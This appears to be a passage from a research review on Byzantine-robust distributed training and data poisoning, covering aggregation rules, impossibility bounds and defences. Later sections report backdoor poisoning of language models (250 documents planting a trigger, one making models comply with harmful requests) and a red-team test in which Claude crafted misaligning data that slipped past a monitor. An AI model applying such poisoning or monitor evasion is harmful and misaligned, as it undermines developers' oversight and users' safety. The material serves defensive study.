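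In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault found a problem with how Krum measures distance. Honest vectors differ a little in each of d coordinates, so the total distance between them grows like √d. Krum uses only this total, so a vector can be as close to the group as an honest one but be badly wrong in a few coordinates. El Mhamdi warned that this may be enough to steer training into a bad local minimum.

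Their answer, *Bulyan*, works in two stages. It first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f vectors. Then, for each coordinate, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. A false vector that passes the first stage can therefore influence a coordinate only if its value there is close to the median. The paper proves that this reduces how far false vectors can shift each coordinate from the order of √d to the order of 1/√d. But Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so with 100 workers it tolerates up to 24 that send false results, about half as many as Krum.

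Bulyan still evaluates each round separately, and small errors can add up over many rounds. Suppose honest noise has a standard deviation of 1 per round, and the false results shift the outcome by 0.1, always in the same direction. That shift is too small to detect in any one round. After 10,000 rounds, independent noise adds up to only about 100, because most of it cancels, while the shift adds up to 1,000. Two attacks published in 2019 and 2020 used this principle and got past the popular rules in experiments.

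Karimireddy and colleagues then proved that no way of merging a single round's vectors can solve the problem, so the server has to use the workers' history. Their theorem covers every method that ignores which worker sent which vector in earlier rounds, including Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the medians. Even on an easy problem whose loss has a single minimum, such a method can be left with an excess loss of the order of δσ²/μ, however long it runs. Here δ is the fraction of workers that send false results, σ² is the variance of the noise in the honest workers' vectors, and μ is a measure of how sharply the loss curves.

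### Momentum

The simplest way to use history is *momentum*, a technique that engineers had long used to speed up training. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

m_t = β · m_{t−1} + (1 − β) · g_t

With β = 0.99, the average covers roughly the last hundred gradients, and the standard deviation of independent noise falls from 1 to about 0.07. A constant shift of 0.1 does not shrink, so it goes from a tenth of the noise to more than the noise. The machines sending false results must then either use a smaller shift or stand out. However, a running average lags behind because it includes gradients computed at parameters that the server has since changed. The proofs therefore tie β to the step size.

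The method assumes that the same workers are Byzantine throughout. If different workers could be Byzantine in each round, their histories would be useless and the impossibility theorem would apply to all algorithms. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance so that nobody can rejoin under a new name.

They combined momentum with a new rule, *centred clipping*. The server starts from the previous round's result, shortens every vector that lies farther away than a set radius, and averages. This takes little more computation than a plain average. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 5 or 11 of the 25 workers sent false results, and centred clipping did best against almost every attack. But their proof covers only cases where at most 10% of workers send false results, and it has a constant of 4,000 that they did not try to reduce.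 The radius is another weakness. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* points out that if all honest workers send 0 and the others send a nonzero number within the radius, the server clips nothing and the result moves away from 0. Centred clipping with a fixed radius therefore has no finite robustness coefficient.

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) removed the 10% limit by proving that momentum makes training converge for any f < n/2 when the server uses the trimmed mean, either median, a variant of Krum or one of two other rules. The proof assumes that honest workers draw from the same data, that their gradients are right on average and that the noise has bounded variance, but not that the noise is small. The method works because the honest workers' running averages move closer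 together as training goes on, so false results can distort training less and less.

They also did 7,560 training runs on image classification, mostly with 15 workers for digits and clothing and 25 for CIFAR-10. When 5 workers sent false results and there was no momentum, at least one of four attacks badly damaged training under every rule. With momentum at β = 0.99, the six rules covered by the theorem came close to the accuracy of training without false results. Momentum alone wasn't enough, since a rule the theorem doesn't cover, which discards the longest vectors, did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without it. Strong momentum protected centred clipping against one attack but made it do much worse against another, in which the attacking workers train on wrong labels.

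In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) worked out how much momentum helps. Apart from a refinement for disagreement that grows with the gradient, the squared gradient levels off at the order of κ(σ² + G²) without momentum and κG² with it. They proved that neither floor can be lower in general by constructing a merging rule that errs as much as κ permits in every round. A particular rule, such as the trimmed mean, may do better. In tests with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, momentum reduced the error under all three attacks but did not close the gap to the honest average.

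Another way to shrink the noise is *variance reduction*, in which workers occasionally compute a full gradient and otherwise send estimates of how it has changed. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), Byz-VR-MARINA, a 2023 method of this kind, has the best convergence guarantees so far.

### Mixing the vectors before merging them

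Momentum removes noise but not the differences between honest workers' data. Allouah and colleagues addressed these differences with *nearest-neighbour mixing*. Before applying any rule, the server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, including itself. On the five numbers above, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.3 all become 1.075, and 100 becomes 25.85. Krum then returns 1.075, exactly the mean of the honest workers' numbers, whereas it returned 1.0 without mixing.

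They proved that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1), which is a large improvement when few workers send false results. With 1 such worker among 100, the bound for Krum falls from 5.9 to about 0.56. With 10, it is about 6.7, slightly worse than without mixing.

In the experiments, mixing helped far more than this bound suggests. Seventeen machines, 4 of them Byzantine, learned to recognise handwritten digits. The honest machines had very different digits in their training data, and all used momentum. With no Byzantine machines, the model reached 98% accuracy. The table gives each rule's accuracy under whichever of five attacks lowered it most. *Bucketing*, an earlier remedy, averages the vectors in small random groups and then merges the averages.

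| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Guessing among ten digits gives 10% accuracy, so Krum without mixing learned nothing under the worst attack. With 17 workers, 4 of them sending false results, mixing worsens the proved bound on Krum's coefficient from 8.4 to about 23, yet it raised accuracy by 60 points. The coefficient is also a poor guide to which rule does best in practice. The trimmed mean has a better bound than the geometric median but did much worse without mixing. The coefficient describes the worst possible list of vectors, which these attacks evidently did not produce.

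The figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of all the methods, because they record the best accuracy at any point during training. Under one attack, the geometric median reached 92% alone but only 81% with mixing. But an operator can't choose the attack, and mixing gave all four rules their highest worst-case accuracy. Even with mixing, the worst attack lowered the model's accuracy by at least 19 points, and a sixth attack might do more damage than these five.

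### Networks without a server, language models and production

The methods so far rely on a server that all workers trust, but decentralised training has no such server. Each machine merges what it receives from others and keeps its own copy of the model, so machines that send false results can send different vectors to different machines and make the copies diverge. The honest machines therefore also have to keep their copies close to one another, which computer scientists call *approximate agreement*. Blanchard and colleagues had dismissed an earlier agreement algorithm because each machine's work grew like n to the power d, which is infeasible when d, the number of model parameters, is in the billions.

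Work on this problem has picked up again. Bareilles and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx that extends (f, κ)-robustness to decentralised networks. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) returns to agreement algorithms, and *Giskard* (2026) combines robust merging with privacy for large networks.

Researchers have also applied these rules to large language models for purposes other than training. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) studies networks in which many independent machines answer users' questions and others score the answers. It uses the median and the trimmed mean to keep dishonest evaluators from distorting the scores. Each score is a single number, so an evaluator cannot hide an error among billions of coordinates.

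*When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) studies teams of language models that pass one another their internal states instead of text. It uses Krum-like rules only as baselines, because the agents read different documents. An honest specialist may be an outlier because it has read something the others have not, and a rule that discards outliers would throw away information the team needs.

None of the studies described here reports that a company uses such a rule to train a model in production. Bareilles and colleagues write that practitioners prefer MultiKrum, but they cite only other research papers as evidence. In 2023 Allouah and colleagues called distributed learning "not yet ready for real-world deployment" because a handful of faulty machines could ruin it. The tests in this section used small image classifiers and at most 25 workers. With 100 workers, comparing all pairs of vectors, as Krum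 does, would take about 50 times as much work as averaging.

A company that trains on its own machines also has alternatives to robust merging. It can give several machines the same work and use error-correcting codes to fix wrong answers, as Karimireddy and colleagues note. If it has a small set of data known to be clean, it can test each worker's vector against that data. According to Farhadkhani and colleagues, this can work even when most workers send false vectors. Robust merging is more useful when the participants are outsiders, such as hospitals, phone owners or users of a video platform. But outsiders' data also differ most from one another, and the guarantees weaken as those differences grow.

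## Poisoned training data and the size of the model

Most outsiders who influence a model do so by writing reviews, captions and comments, rather than by sending gradients. A company computes the gradients from this data on machines it trusts. Inserting or altering data to corrupt the model is called *data poisoning*. Fake accounts make this easy. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) notes that Facebook reported removing about 6 billion of them in 2019.

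### From false gradients to false data

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) notes that any set of records, however false, produces some gradient. A merging rule that tolerates arbitrary vectors from f participants therefore also tolerates arbitrary data from them.

The converse is less obvious. A liar who sends gradients can choose a new vector in every round, while a liar who supplies records is stuck with the gradients those records produce. One might hope that poisoners are weaker and that a weaker defence is enough to stop them. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that this hope fails for a class of personalised systems. In these, each user n has a personal model θₙ trained on the user's own data Dₙ, and all users share a common model ρ. Training minimises

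Σₙ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σₙ R(ρ, θₙ)

Here Lₙ is the loss on user n's data, and R is a penalty that grows as the personal model moves away from the common one. The theorem assumes that

- each Lₙ is convex, which rules out separate valleys,
- the step size is constant,
- R is proportional to the distance between the two models, its square or a smoothed version of it, and
- any user who supplies enough honest data gets a personal model as close as they like to the one they prefer, with high probability, whatever the others send.

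Under these assumptions, a user can steer ρ to a chosen target by sending gradients that converge if and only if the user can bring ρ as close as they like to that target with a fixed dataset.

The poisoner exploits the last assumption. Suppose R is the squared distance, the model has one parameter, and nine honest users with plenty of data all prefer the value 1. The common model is then the average of the personal models. A tenth user who wants the common model to be 5 needs a personal model of 41, since (9 × 1 + 41)/10 = 5. The system gives each user the personal model that their data support, so the tenth user only has to supply enough data consistent with 41. The paper proves that linear regression and logistic regression, the standard simple methods for predicting a number and a yes-or-no answer respectively, satisfy the assumption.

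In a test on handwritten digits, one user wanted a model that would read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. With 2,000 records, this user overcame ten honest users who had 60,000 between them. Replacing the squared distance with the plain distance, which limits one user's influence on ρ, defeated the gradient version of the attack.

Poisoning is also harder to prove than a false gradient. A poisoner can hand over the whole dataset and show that every computation on it was correct. In content moderation, where people disagree about which words are abusive, the poisoner can claim that the labels are sincere. Farhadkhani and colleagues warn that discarding such data as outliers may exclude the views of minorities.

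### What changes with neural networks

The theorem does not cover deep neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Swapping two neurons can also leave what the network computes unchanged, so a user has no single preferred list of parameters. The theory does apply to a network's last layer if the operator freezes all the others.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested whether poisoners could match false gradients anyway. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and assumed a very capable attacker who knows the model's current parameters and has a sample of similar photographs. This attacker can also add new images at every training step, whereas most real poisoners post their data only once. Even this attacker is limited, because a CIFAR-10 image consists of only 3,072 numbers. The model has far more parameters,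 so there are many gradients that no image can produce.

With plain averaging, false gradients making up 1% of each batch reduced accuracy to 10%, which is no better than guessing. The same share of poisoned images made training diverge in three runs out of four. Against a version of MultiKrum set to tolerate 10% false inputs, 5% poisoned images still did severe damage, and the rule accepted about 91% of them. This is compatible with the bound Bareilles and colleagues proved for MultiKrum, because the bound grows with the variance of the honest gradients, and gradients from single photographs vary widely.

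Poisoning did much less harm when the model trained with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that rescales each step. With 20% poisoned images, the best accuracy fell from 67% to between 61% and 63%, although reaching it took 17 to 34 passes through the data instead of 4. Requiring the poisoned images to stay close to real photographs also weakened the attack. Poisoned data can therefore damage neural networks as much as false gradients can, but less reliably.

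### The poison of dimensionality

Hoang (2024) proved in *The poison of dimensionality* that robustly merging the gradients of individual training records can fail completely as a defence against poisoning when the model has too many parameters. This defence treats each record as a worker, which is an obvious approach if a poisoner is roughly as dangerous as a Byzantine worker.

He considers linear and logistic regression with D parameters, one for each feature of a record. The training set contains H honest records and P poisoned ones, and nothing marks which are which. The attackers choose both the features and the labels of the poisoned records. Without a defence, they can make any model the best fit to the data with a single poisoned record. The defence merges the gradients with the geometric median or with a clipped mean, which shortens long vectors before averaging. If honest records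 are in the majority, attackers cannot dictate the merged gradient under either rule.

They can nevertheless dictate the model. The theorem requires that

- the honest feature vectors are independent draws from a distribution with no preferred direction,
- D ≥ 1024,
- H ≥ 6272 · D ln D, and
- D ≥ 169 · H²/P².

Then, for any target model, with probability at least 1 − 2/D over the draw of honest records, there are P poisoned records that make the merged gradient exactly zero at the target. If training reaches the target, it stays there. For D = 1024, the probability is at least 99.8%. This holds however accurately the honest records are labelled, and the poisoned records can have features that are statistically indistinguishable from honest ones.

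The reason is that only a small part of each honest gradient points where the model ought to go. In these models, the gradient from one record is a multiple of its feature vector, so an honest gradient points along a random line. In a space with many dimensions, a random line is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. With D parameters, the useful part is typically about 1/√D of the gradient's length, which is 10% for a hundred parameters and 0.1% for a million. The rest is perpendicular to the useful direction and mostly cancels out when the server adds many gradients.

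If clipping limits every gradient to length 1, the combined pull of the H honest records in the right direction is of the order of H/√D. The P poisoned records can all pull in the same direction, for a total of P. Hoang's proof shows that the expected honest pull is at most 12H/√D. The theorem requires P ≥ 13H/√D, which leaves some room for chance and is equivalent to D ≥ 169H²/P².

With 100 honest records for every poisoned one, the threshold is 169 × 100², or about 1.7 million parameters, and Hoang concludes that secure training requires a model no larger than that. With ten honest records per poisoned one, the threshold falls to 16,900 parameters. Collecting more data does not raise the threshold if the poisoned share stays the same, whereas the usual advice is to use larger models when there is more data.

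The theorem proves that models above the threshold of 1.7 million parameters are vulnerable, but not that models below it are safe. It also depends on the condition on H, which at 1.7 million parameters requires about 150 billion honest records. Hoang offers an alternative for smaller datasets, P ≥ 728 · √(H ln D), but with one poisoned record per hundred honest ones, this still requires about 76 billion honest records. The theorem therefore does not prove that a linear model with two million parameters and a billion records, 1% of them poisoned, is vulnerable, though it may well be.

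### Throwing features away

Hoang proposes hiding most of the input from the model, so that attackers have fewer directions to exploit. To test this, he generated 5,000 honest records in which the first features mattered most, kept only the first d features, and trained with the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, neither of which the theorem covers. As d grew, the error first fell because the model had more information, then rose because the attackers had more directions to exploit, eventually exceeding the error of a model with every parameter set to zero. The best d was smaller when there were more poisoned records.

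In the experiment, two poisoned records out of 5,002 were enough to badly damage linear regression with the trimmed mean. The model had at most 5,000 parameters, while the theorem's threshold at that proportion of poisoned records is about a billion. The damage fell short of full control of the model, but it shows that poisoning can do serious harm to models far smaller than the threshold.

He found the same U-shaped curve on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images. He converted each image into d random features and used the trimmed mean to train a linear classifier with 10d parameters on them. Large classifiers did very badly even when at most 1% of the inputs were poisoned. At the lower levels of contamination, a batch of 1,000 images contained one poisoned input. But the attackers in these tests sent gradients directly, and they would have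 had less freedom if they had been limited to real images.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to modern systems. Real features usually do have preferred directions. Hoang estimates that attackers who can change only the labels of existing records are √D times less harmful. The theorem also assumes that training has no penalty on large parameters, and such a penalty can rule out some targets. For neural networks, he has only an informal argument, which suggests a threshold on the order of H²/P² times the number of classes. He expects the true threshold to be higher, because a network's gradients do not point in uniformly random directions and attackers cannot always find data that produce the gradient they want.

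A platform could also group records by account and count each account as one worker. A troll farm would then gain nothing from posting more with the same accounts. Hoang conjectures that, if every honest account supplies N records that follow the same true model, the threshold rises roughly in proportion to N. He has not proved this. The system would be more vulnerable if honest accounts disagreed with one another.

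### Two hundred and fifty documents

Language models learn from text that anyone can publish, and their developers do not normally merge gradients robustly. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on poisoning such models. To find out whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents, the researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest had over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on either half or twice that many tokens per parameter.

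The poisoned documents were meant to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the model would produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise, a behaviour chosen because it was harmless and easy to measure. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

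Hoang's theorem does not explain this result. If each token counts as a record, the largest model saw about 620,000 clean records for every poisoned one. At that ratio, the theorem applies only to models with at least about 65 trillion parameters, and this one had 13 billion. If the data grow in proportion to the model, the theorem requires the number of poisoned records to grow with the square root of the number of parameters, but Souly and colleagues found that it hardly needs to grow. This is probably because planting a backdoor is much easier than taking full control of the model. Clean documents do not contain the trigger, so nothing in them trains the model to behave normally after it.

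The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, and again when they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). In the fine-tuning tests, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned text had been spread through the training data. The researchers had too few cases to explain why the rate varied.

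### Data that pass inspection

Developers can also screen the data before training. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this defence at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They asked Claude for training data that would make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The researchers call the test deliberately one-sided, since an outside attacker would not usually have the monitor to practise on and would also face Anthropic's other defences. The study shows that such data exist and that an automated search can find them, but it does not estimate how often real attackers would succeed.

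Some harmful data also get past filters without being designed to. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) studied models trained on false facts and found that content filters missed data that looked benign but made the model misaligned. The misalignment was broad enough for standard benchmarks to detect after training. A backdoor would be harder to detect because a test without the trigger would not reveal it.

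In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that the same data can be harmless in one training set and harmful in another. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and every prompt requesting a list mentioned the name Michael. A model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists, whose prompts mentioned other names or none, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

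The extra training does not explain this, because training on twenty times as many of Michael's lists, with no ordinary ones, produced at most 4% German answers. When the researchers held the total at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59% with 30% of the lists poisoned, and it vanished when all or none were poisoned.

They found the same effect in other settings:

| Poisoned data | Behaviour measured when the trigger is present | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
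|---|---|---|---|
| Archaic bird names | Answers in a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading script | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled digits with a white patch | Other digits with the patch read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (writing numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so those data alone cannot establish which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, and nothing unusual shows up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task, which leaves the trigger. This fits their findings that clean data strengthen the backdoor most when they closely resemble the poison, and that unrelated instructions alone do not produce the effect. A minimum amount of poison is still necessary.

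A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone may therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe. Souly and colleagues had found that adding clean data hardly weakens a backdoor, but in these experiments it created one.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

One kind of defence does not need to identify the poisoned data. Its designers call it *certified* because it comes with a theorem about each individual answer. Levine and Feizi published a version in 2021 called Deep Partition Aggregation, which Hoang lists among the main defences.

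The operator divides the training data into k separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part based on its content, so inserting a record does not move the others. To classify an input, the operator runs all k models and takes the most common answer.

An inserted record can affect only the model trained on its part. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, then P inserted records cannot change the answer as long as

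2P < a − b

For example, if 800 of 1,000 models choose one answer and 200 choose another, the lead is 600, and no 299 inserted records could have changed the result. Deleting a record also affects one part, but altering a record can affect two, because its new content may send it to a different part.

The guarantee always holds for the stated number of poisoned records, and it covers neural networks as well as linear models. It needs no assumption about what the poison looks like, and it applies to inputs that contain a trigger. It is stated in terms of the number of poisoned records, which is the quantity that mattered in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But it shows only that P poisoned records could not have changed the answer, which may still be wrong.

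Bouaziz and colleagues object that such defences require training very many models. This need not take much more computation in total, since each model is trained on only 1/k of the data. The larger problems come when the models are used, because every question has to go to all k of them, and each is less accurate because it has learned from so little data. Weaker models also disagree more, which shrinks the lead that the guarantee depends on.

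This defense is impractical for language models. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer needs a lead of more than 500 votes, so the operator needs at least 501 models even if they all agree. Dividing the 260 billion training tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest model among them leaves about 520 million each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for the original. The models would also have to vote on every word they write, with a large enough lead each time.

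Splitting the data among many models takes less computation for fine-tuning, because all the models can start from the same pretrained one if nobody has poisoned it. But withstanding the 5,000 poisoned lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiment would still take more than 10,000 models, each trained on about ten examples.

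## Why accuracy and security conflict

The defences against poisoning all reduce accuracy, whether they hide features from the model or split its training data among hundreds of smaller ones. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (revised 2023), El Mhamdi, Hoang, Guerraoui and five colleagues argue that no better defence will avoid this loss, because a large model cannot be both highly accurate and secure. They call a model secure if it doesn't reveal what individual users wrote and can't be steered by users who lie.

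### From users' text to an average

Large models need a lot of text to train on. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and all the world's books have perhaps 10¹³. A billion people who each write 300 words a day produce about 10¹⁵ words in a decade, so developers have an incentive to train on that text. Social media conversations made up half of the training data for PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, and web pages made up another 27%.

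The model also has to retain much of this text. Accuracy has kept rising with model size, and large models often do best when they fit their training data exactly. The paper supports this with a rough estimate that a model would need 10¹³ parameters to converse as well as a human, if conversation requires only 1% of the brain's about 10¹⁵ synapses.

The users who write the text disagree with one another, so they would complete "vaccines are" or "the greatest tennis player of all time is" differently, however much text each supplied. Each user also supplies only a small sample, which adds random differences to the real ones.

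Training uses *mean estimation*, the task of averaging vectors that users submit, to combine users' gradients at every step. Conversely, suppose each user n has a vector xₙ and the loss is the sum of the squared distances ‖θ − xₙ‖². The best θ is then the average of the users' vectors, so a method that could train every model securely could also compute every average securely. Some training problems are therefore as hard as averaging, but this doesn't show that language modelling is one of them.

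The argument ends with a theorem that nobody can compute an average securely beyond a certain precision.

### Ten numbers, two possible truths

Suppose ten users each send a number to a server. Eight send −1 and two send +1. We know that two of the ten are lying, but not which two. If the liars are the two who sent +1, the honest mean is −1. If they are two of those who sent −1, the honest users sent six −1s and two +1s, so the honest mean is (−6 + 2)/8 = −0.5.

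As in the proof of the minimum robustness coefficient, the server receives the same numbers in both cases and has to give the same answer. The two possible means are 0.5 apart, so any answer is at least 0.25 away from one of them, however much computing power the server has.

A server that outputs −0.75 is off by 0.25 in both situations. The median is −1, which is correct if the minority is lying but off by 0.5 if the minority is honest. To be immune to these two liars, a server must also ignore two honest people who hold the same unusual view.

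The general proof has the same structure. Among N users, f are liars, and every vector has length at most Δ, the *radius*. Place N − f vectors at distance Δ from zero in one direction and f vectors at distance Δ in the opposite direction. The two possible honest means are then 2fΔ/(N − f) apart, so no method can guarantee a squared error below

f²Δ² / (N − f)²

For the ten numbers, this gives 4/64 = 0.0625, the square of 0.25. The paper assumes that the radius grows like √d, where d is the number of parameters, which is true if each entry of a vector is about 1 in size. With 10¹² parameters, the radius is a million. If one user in a thousand lies, the squared error cannot fall below about 10⁶.

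### How bad is an error of a million?

Spread over 10¹² parameters, a squared error of 10⁶ is a typical error of only 0.001 per parameter, for parameters of size 1. The smallest guaranteed error is f/(N − f) times the radius, so the number of parameters matters only through the assumption about the radius.

Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of harm, because an error of a given size can be disastrous or negligible depending on its direction relative to the input. A linear model with 10¹² features, each +1 or −1, and parameters of size about 1 typically has an output of size around a million. An attacker who shifts every parameter by 0.001, matching the sign of each shift to the corresponding feature of one chosen input, changes the output for that input by 10⁹, a thousand times its normal size. On an unrelated input the shifts mostly cancel, and the output changes by only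 about 1,000.

When users' vectors point in very different directions, most of their length cancels out in the average, so an error that is small compared with the radius can still be large compared with the honest mean. In the linear models of Hoang's dimensionality theorem, the useful part of an honest gradient would be about a millionth of its length at this size.

The theorem concerns the worst case, in which honest users fall into two opposite camps. Attackers choose only their own vectors, so they cannot create this split, but they can exploit the divisions that exist. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, tested an attack called *mimic*, in which the false workers all copy one honest worker. No server can filter out an exact copy of an honest vector. With 25 workers, 5 of them false, and different digits on different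 honest machines, a digit classifier reached 37% accuracy with Krum, 64% with the coordinate-wise median and 79% with the geometric median, compared with 93% with plain averaging. The attack gives one worker's data six times their proper weight, which hardly changes an average but can change the result of a rule that favours the most common vectors.

The assumption about the radius is the weakest part of the calculation. In the proof, all the disagreement lies along a single line. If the honest vectors are instead independent draws from a distribution whose standard deviation is at most s in every direction, they can still be about s√d long, but they differ from one another in many directions. False vectors that move the average must push it in the same direction, which raises the variance in that direction above what honest users would produce, so an algorithm can find and remove them. *Recent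 Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) surveys methods whose error under this assumption is on the order of s√p, where p is the share of false vectors. With s = 1 and one false vector in a thousand, the squared error is around 0.001 instead of a million.

Even if every user is honest, the average of N such vectors typically differs from the true mean by s√(d/N), where d is the number of parameters. To keep this error small, N has to grow with d. A model with a trillion parameters would need more than a trillion independent users.

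Three of the eight researchers soon published a criticism of earlier bounds. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, called the established lower bounds for users with different data "essentially vacuous". Those bounds assume that a single number G limits how much honest gradients differ, whatever the model's parameters. Even simple regression can violate this. If one worker's gradient is θ and another's is always 0, the difference grows without limit as θ grows. They therefore allowed the variance of honest gradients to reach G² + B² · ‖gradient‖², where the last factor is the squared length of the average honest gradient. For losses with a single valley, they proved that no method can guarantee an excess loss below

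G²/(8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

As before, μ measures how sharply the loss curves. This bound is about the model's performance, and the number of parameters matters only if it affects G, B or μ. But guarantees become impossible once the share of false workers reaches 1/(2 + B²), which is a quarter when B² = 2, whereas earlier theory put the limit at a half. In an experiment with ten honest workers who each held images of a single digit, four robust rules combined with mixing all failed when more than a quarter of the workers were false.

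### When honest users agree

If honest users all hold the same value and outnumber the liars, the median returns that value exactly. Similarly, in training, Allouah and colleagues found an error floor proportional to G², which disappears when honest workers have identical data. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that when honest workers draw random samples from a common source, liars slow training but cannot stop the gradient from shrinking towards zero.

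*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* accepts these results but denies that they apply to language. The results require users to agree, and each user to supply enough data for that agreement to be detectable. A gradient computed from m records typically differs from that user's true gradient by s√(d/m), where d is the number of parameters. Someone who writes 300 words a day produces about 1.1 million words in a decade. Even if every word counted as a separate record, the error for a model with a trillion parameters would be about 950s.

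Users can also agree in the weaker sense that their gradients match even though their data differ. Here the paper's premises conflict, because a large enough model may fit everybody's data at once. At its best parameters, every honest user's gradient is then zero. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach such a point despite false workers, with no error floor, because the honest gradients grow more alike and the false ones stand out. The proof requires G = 0 and B² < 1/(60cδ), where δ is the share of false workers and c is a constant of the aggregation rule. With c = 1 and one false worker in a thousand, B² has to be below about 17.

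For the tennis question, though, a model can satisfy everyone only if it tells the users apart and remembers whom each one prefers, which is bad for their privacy. A perfect fit to honest data also doesn't determine how the model responds to inputs that no honest user wrote, such as the trigger phrase that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents.

### The price of hiding one person

*Differential privacy*, which workers can achieve by adding noise to their gradients, applies to any computation on people's data. A randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set X of possible results,

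P[M(D) ∈ X] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ X] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%, so someone studying the result can hardly tell whether that person took part. With ε = 14, the value the impossibility paper reports for Apple's iOS 10, one person's data can multiply that probability by up to about 1.2 million.

To train a model this way, developers usually shorten each gradient to a fixed length before they add the noise. Replacing one person's vector can move an average of N vectors by up to 2Δ/N, in any direction. The noise has to hide this movement, so it needs a spread of the order of Δ/N in each of the d directions, and its total length is of the order of Δ√d/N. Kattis and Nikolov (2016), in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width*, proved that no method can do much better. If all that is known about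 the vectors is that their length is at most Δ, the smallest squared error that a method can guarantee is of the order of

σ(ε, δ)² · dΔ² / N²

The factor σ(ε, δ) grows as the privacy requirement becomes stricter and is about 7 for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The formula stops applying when its value comes close to Δ², because a method that ignores the data and always answers zero has a squared error of at most Δ².

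El Mhamdi and his co-authors again set Δ = √d. The squared error then grows like d²/N², and they conclude that accuracy requires far more users than parameters. But as a share of the radius, the error is about σ√d/N. With a trillion parameters, keeping that share small requires many more than 7 million users, and the largest platforms have billions. As with the bound for liars, an error that is small compared with the radius may still be large compared with the honest mean. Adding users reduces the error from privacy, but not the error from lying if the share of liars stays the same.

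The accuracy lost to privacy also depends on how users differ. Dagan, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Dimension-free Private Mean Estimation for Anisotropic Distributions*, showed that if the variation is concentrated in a few known directions, the number of people needed does not have to grow with the number of parameters. By contrast, for a given total amount of variation, robust averaging is most accurate when users differ a little in many directions. Data that reduce the accuracy lost to privacy therefore tend to increase the accuracy lost to robustness, and vice versa.

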